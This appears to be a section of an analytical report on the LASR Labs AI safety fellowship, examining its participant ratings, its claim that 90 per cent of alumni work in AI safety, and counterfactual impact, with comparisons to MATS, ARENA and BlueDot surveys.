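It is also hard to tell how much of an acceptance is due to the participants. The paper on high-stakes interactions has seven authors, and three were senior researchers. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov supervised the project, and the team thanked the other two, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and David Krueger, for guidance and support. Mary Phuong supervised and co-wrote *CoT Red-Handed*. Experienced researchers know which questions reviewers will find interesting and how to present an answer, and the participants choose from projects that others have proposed. However, participants are listed first on both papers, and in machine learning the first authors have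 normally done most of the work. An acceptance is therefore reasonable evidence that a team and its supervisor did competent research together, but weaker evidence of what any one participant could do alone.

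## How participants rated the programme and where they went next

Open Philanthropy funded LASR Labs to help people move into full-time AI safety careers, so participants' later work is the most direct test of whether the programme succeeds. Neither LASR Labs nor Arcadia Impact appears to have published a retrospective or an alumni survey. Almost all the public evidence about participants' opinions and later jobs comes from posts inviting applications, which give few details about how the information was gathered.

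### Ratings from one cohort

In October 2024, a few weeks after the Summer 2024 round ended, LASR Labs reported that participants rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.25 out of 10 on average, and that its net promoter score was +75.

A net promoter score comes from asking people how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend something:

*Net promoter score* = percentage answering 9 or 10 − percentage answering 0 to 6

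Answers of 7 and 8 count only towards the total number of respondents, and the score can range from −100 to +100. LASR Labs presumably calculated both results from the same question, so the second adds little information to the first.

The post doesn't give the number of respondents, and as few as four people could have produced both results. In a group of fewer than 50, whole-number answers can average 9.25 only if its size is a multiple of four. The round seems to have had four teams of four, so 4, 8, 12 or 16 people would have replied. The table compares the smallest possible group with one way the whole cohort could have answered.

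| Respondents | Answers | Average | Answering 9 or 10 | Answering 0 to 6 | Net promoter score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10, 10, 9 and 8 | 9.25 | 75% | 0% | +75 |
| 16 | Fourteen 10s and two 4s | 9.25 | 87.5% | 12.5% | +75 |

If only four people replied, all of them were happy with the programme, but the other 12 people's opinions are unknown. If those 12 had given an average of 7, the cohort's average would have been about 7.6. If everyone replied, the average is accurate, but two people could still have been quite dissatisfied.

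High ratings are also common among programmes of this kind. ARENA, a five-week course in machine learning for AI safety, runs in the same London office. The 27 participants in its autumn 2025 course rated their enjoyment at 8.9 out of 10 on average. The 29 in the next course rated theirs at 9.7, according to ARENA's report in early 2026.

The course with the higher rating ended with fewer confirmed job offers. Four people on the autumn course had confirmed offers of full-time AI safety work when it ended. ARENA reported none at the end of the next course, when four people were in recruitment processes, 24 were applying or planning to apply, and one already worked in the field part-time.

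LASR Labs has not included ratings in its calls for applications since then. Later participants received a stipend and, from Summer 2025, met stricter entry requirements, so the 2024 results may not apply to them.

The October 2024 post also included three testimonials, which the organisers selected. One participant praised a "very hands-on" supervisor and said they felt more capable as a researcher. Another valued the office for its sense of community and career opportunities, and the third planned to work full-time on AI safety research. These comments show what some people liked, but the organisers had no reason to quote anyone who was disappointed.

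### From four jobs to 90 per cent

LASR Labs gave its earliest and most precise statement about jobs in April 2024, when it reported that three people from the previous cohort worked at UK AISI and another worked on the OpenAI team that tests models for dangerous capabilities. AI Safety Hub had named all 22 participants in its write-up of that cohort, so these four made up 18 per cent of it.

That percentage is a minimum for April 2024. Several others were still working with their supervisors or doing AI safety research as part of a PhD, but LASR Labs didn't say how many. All four jobs went to people from the unpaid 2023 round, which ran before the programme had its current name and form.

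Later posts named more employers but stopped giving the number of people at each.

| Date | What LASR Labs reported | Employers named |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Four jobs, plus "several others" in research or PhDs | UK AISI, OpenAI |
| October 2024 | No number; "many more" in research or PhDs | UK AISI, OpenAI, Leap Labs, def/acc |
| Spring 2025 | No number; "many more" in research or PhDs | UK AISI, Apollo Research, OpenAI, Open Philanthropy |
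| Early 2026 | 90 per cent in "AI safety/security" | UK AISI, Apollo Research, OpenAI, Coefficient Giving |
| August 2026 | 90 per cent in "AI safety/security" | As in early 2026, plus Geodesic Research and the EU AI Act office |

The 90 per cent figure seems to have first appeared in early 2026, when LASR Labs was recruiting for its Summer 2026 round. The earlier figure of 18 per cent covers two employers and one cohort, while the later one covers all previous cohorts and an unspecified range of work, so the increase does not measure improvement.

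LASR Labs doesn't explain how it calculated the figure or how many alumni it included. The programme had 22 participants in 2023, about 16 in Summer 2024 and 39 in 2025, or about 77 in total. If the organisers counted all of them, about 69 had gone into AI safety or security. They may instead have left out the Summer 2025 cohort, whose members had finished only a few months earlier and might still have been looking for work.

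It is also unclear when the count was made. LASR Labs repeated the same percentage in August 2026, after the Winter 2026 cohort had finished. The organisers may have updated the count and got the same result, or they may have reused the old figure. "Gone on to work" could also include people who took a job in the field and later left it.

If the figure comes from a survey, its reliability depends heavily on the response rate. If a fraction *r* of alumni replied and a fraction *s* of those worked in AI safety, the true share for all alumni could be anywhere from *rs*, if no non-respondents worked in the field, to *rs* + (1 − *r*), if all of them did. With half of the alumni replying and 90 per cent of those in AI safety, the range is 45 to 95 per cent. The organisers may have avoided this problem by looking everyone up, which would be practical with so few people.

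The definition of AI safety work could matter just as much. MATS, a larger research fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London, surveyed its alumni in 2024. Of the respondents, 49 per cent had a job or internship in AI alignment or control (work to make AI systems behave as intended, or to limit the harm if they don't), and another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. MATS combined the two groups to report 78 per cent, but a reader interested only in jobs and internships would use 49 per cent.

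LASR Labs doesn't say whether its 90 per cent includes independent researchers, PhD students, people on short contracts or those who joined another fellowship. Its list of employers includes a grantmaker and a regulator, so the figure evidently covers more than technical research. That is a reasonable way to count contributions to the field, but broader than the programme's aim of preparing people for technical AI safety teams. In March 2026, Nawab wrote that 90 per cent of alumni work in "AI safety" after the programme, without mentioning security. The two descriptions would give different percentages if some alumni work only in security.

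Comparable programmes report slightly lower figures. MATS told applicants for its summer 2026 round that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. Christopher Clay also found about 80 per cent in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS but not LASR Labs. Clay searched LinkedIn, so he missed people who hadn't listed their fellowship there. He also had no formal definition of AI safety work and described the judgements as "eyeballing it a bit". Given these differences in method, LASR Labs' figure being ten percentage points higher doesn't show that its alumni do better.

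It would also help to know what the remaining 10 per cent do. Someone who returns to an unrelated job has cost the programme some money, but someone who uses the training to make AI systems more powerful might increase the risks the programme aims to reduce. Clay estimated that about 30 people in the dataset, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams.

Outsiders could check much of this, because AI Safety Hub published the names of the 2023 participants and later participants' names appear on their papers. Hofstätter's move to Apollo Research, for example, is easy to confirm.

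### Would they have found the work anyway?

Even if the 90 per cent figure is accurate, it doesn't show how much LASR Labs contributed, because admissions are very selective. Hardie told Gaspar that participants were typically "already fairly motivated" by AI safety, so many probably intended to work in the field before they applied. Some of the good results may therefore be a selection effect, meaning that they come from admitting such people rather than from changing them.

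The programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. LASR Labs made the difference for one participant in ten if 80 per cent of them would have entered AI safety anyway, and for half if only 40 per cent would have. LASR Labs has not published an estimate of how many would have entered the field without the programme.

A useful first step is to find out how many participants already work in the field when they join. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, did this for its 2022 AI alignment course by examining application forms. Its report, *2022 AI Alignment Course impact*, estimates that only 18 of the 342 people accepted, or 5 per cent, were already working on AI safety. Staff later searched for every participant online, so their count didn't depend on who answered a survey. LASR Labs also collects applicants' CVs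 and could make the same comparison.

That would still leave out people who were about to enter the field. One of the 31 people ARENA selected for its autumn 2025 course took an outside job instead, and some of LASR Labs' participants could presumably have done the same.

There are still good reasons to think the programme helps. Participants write a paper they can show to employers and spend three months with a supervisor who can describe how they work. Some supervisors also work for potential employers. Of the nine current and recent supervisors LASR Labs named in August 2026, three worked at UK AISI and one at Apollo Research, both of which have hired alumni. A supervisor at either organisation can recommend a participant directly to colleagues.

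Participants can also make contacts through the shared office. ARENA asked its autumn 2025 participants how valuable it was to be based there, and 23 of the 27 gave the highest rating. One particularly valued meeting people from other programmes, including LASR Labs.

MATS alumni have described similar benefits. Of the 106 people included in an analysis of a 2025 MATS survey, 32 said that research or technical skills had helped them, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the analysis, successful alumni were more likely to respond, and the answers are personal opinions, since respondents can't know how their careers would have gone otherwise.

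Employers' caution may make these benefits more important. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and concluded that very selective hiring was keeping promising people out of AI safety. If so, a paper or a trusted reference could decide whether a capable, motivated candidate gets a job. MATS recommended standardised evaluations by mentors, which would help employers compare candidates from different teams.

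But job scarcity also complicates the argument. If an alumnus takes a post that another capable applicant would have filled, the field gains only the difference between their contributions. It gains more if the employer would otherwise have left the post empty, or if the alumnus starts a new project.

The programme may also lead some people to enter AI safety sooner than they otherwise would have. Someone who starts a year earlier adds a year of useful work, which is much less than the whole career added by someone who would never have entered the field without the programme. Both would count equally towards the 90 per cent.

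### How MATS and ARENA approached these questions

MATS and ARENA have published much more about their methods than LASR Labs has. The table compares LASR Labs' claim with the 2024 MATS alumni survey and ARENA's report on its autumn 2025 course.

| | LASR Labs, 2026 | MATS, 2024 | ARENA, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | "Alumni from previous cohorts" | Alumni of the first four rounds | One cohort |
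| Responses | Not stated | 72 people, or 46 per cent | All 27 participants |
| Timing | Not stated | Months to years after the programme | Just before the course and on its last day |
| Work reported | 90 per cent in AI safety or security | 49 per cent in jobs or internships, 29 per cent independent | Four people with confirmed full-time offers |
| Counterfactual question | None published | Would the publication or job progress have happened without MATS? | How long would it take to learn the material alone? |

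Because MATS stated its response rate, readers can estimate how much the missing replies might matter. Of the 46 per cent of alumni who responded, 78 per cent were doing alignment work, so the share for all alumni could be anywhere from 36 to 90 per cent. MATS staff acknowledged in a comment that the survey was incomplete and said they were researching where each person had ended up, using usually public information.

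In the same survey, 8 per cent of the alumni who described their progress through job applications said MATS had made no contribution, while 49 per cent said it had improved their research or technical skills. Thirty-eight per cent said it had given them "legible career capital", achievements that an employer can easily recognise. For publications, 78 per cent said theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme.

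Combining those two answers may make the result look stronger than it is, because someone who says "possibly" might think it quite likely that they would have published anyway. People may also give too much credit to a programme that they enjoyed and that paid them, or too little to their own ability. MATS had no comparison group to check their answers against.

MATS asked whether it had harmed anyone's career and published some of the criticism. One person thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their previous job. Another found the experience slightly negative overall and said it had slowed their involvement in AI safety. LASR Labs may have received similar comments, but it has published only favourable ones.

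ARENA avoided missing replies by surveying everyone at the start and end of the course. Participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 10.8 weeks on average, compared with four on the course. This suggests that the course saves time, but the participants hadn't tried learning the material alone. The estimate also doesn't show whether they would have entered the field without the course.

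ARENA's measures of skill also depend on self-assessment. Participants' average confidence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to 6.1 out of 10, but some realised during the course that they had overrated themselves at the start. ARENA asked participants in the next course how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers said their ratings had been too high, too low and about right, so there was no clear correction to make.

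ARENA ran its survey on the last day of the course, when most people haven't had time to find a job. Of the 27 participants, 23 were still applying or planning to, and the four confirmed offers included offers to continue existing work. ARENA would need to contact the same people a year or so later to learn how many had entered the field.

A better test would compare participants with applicants who were interviewed but narrowly missed a place. The two groups would have similar abilities and interests, so a difference in their later careers would more likely come from the programme. LASR Labs receives enough applications to try this, but its cohorts are so small that it would have to combine several to get a reasonably precise answer.

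### What Arcadia reports to its funders

LASR Labs may have better evidence than it has published. Hardie told Gaspar that Arcadia usually sends funders a main report on the past year, with links to more detailed reports on individual projects. Because grantmakers have little time, Hardie advised other organisations to concentrate on "the big wins" instead of explaining everything they had done, and to let readers go to the details if they want them.

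Hardie also said that transparency helps, and recommended Open Philanthropy's guidance on explaining the reasoning and evidence behind claims. An organisation can follow both pieces of advice if readers can get from its summary to the full results. LASR Labs' calls for applications give the best results but don't link to a fuller account of ratings or careers. People deciding whether to apply therefore don't know how it arrived at 90 per cent, though its funders may.
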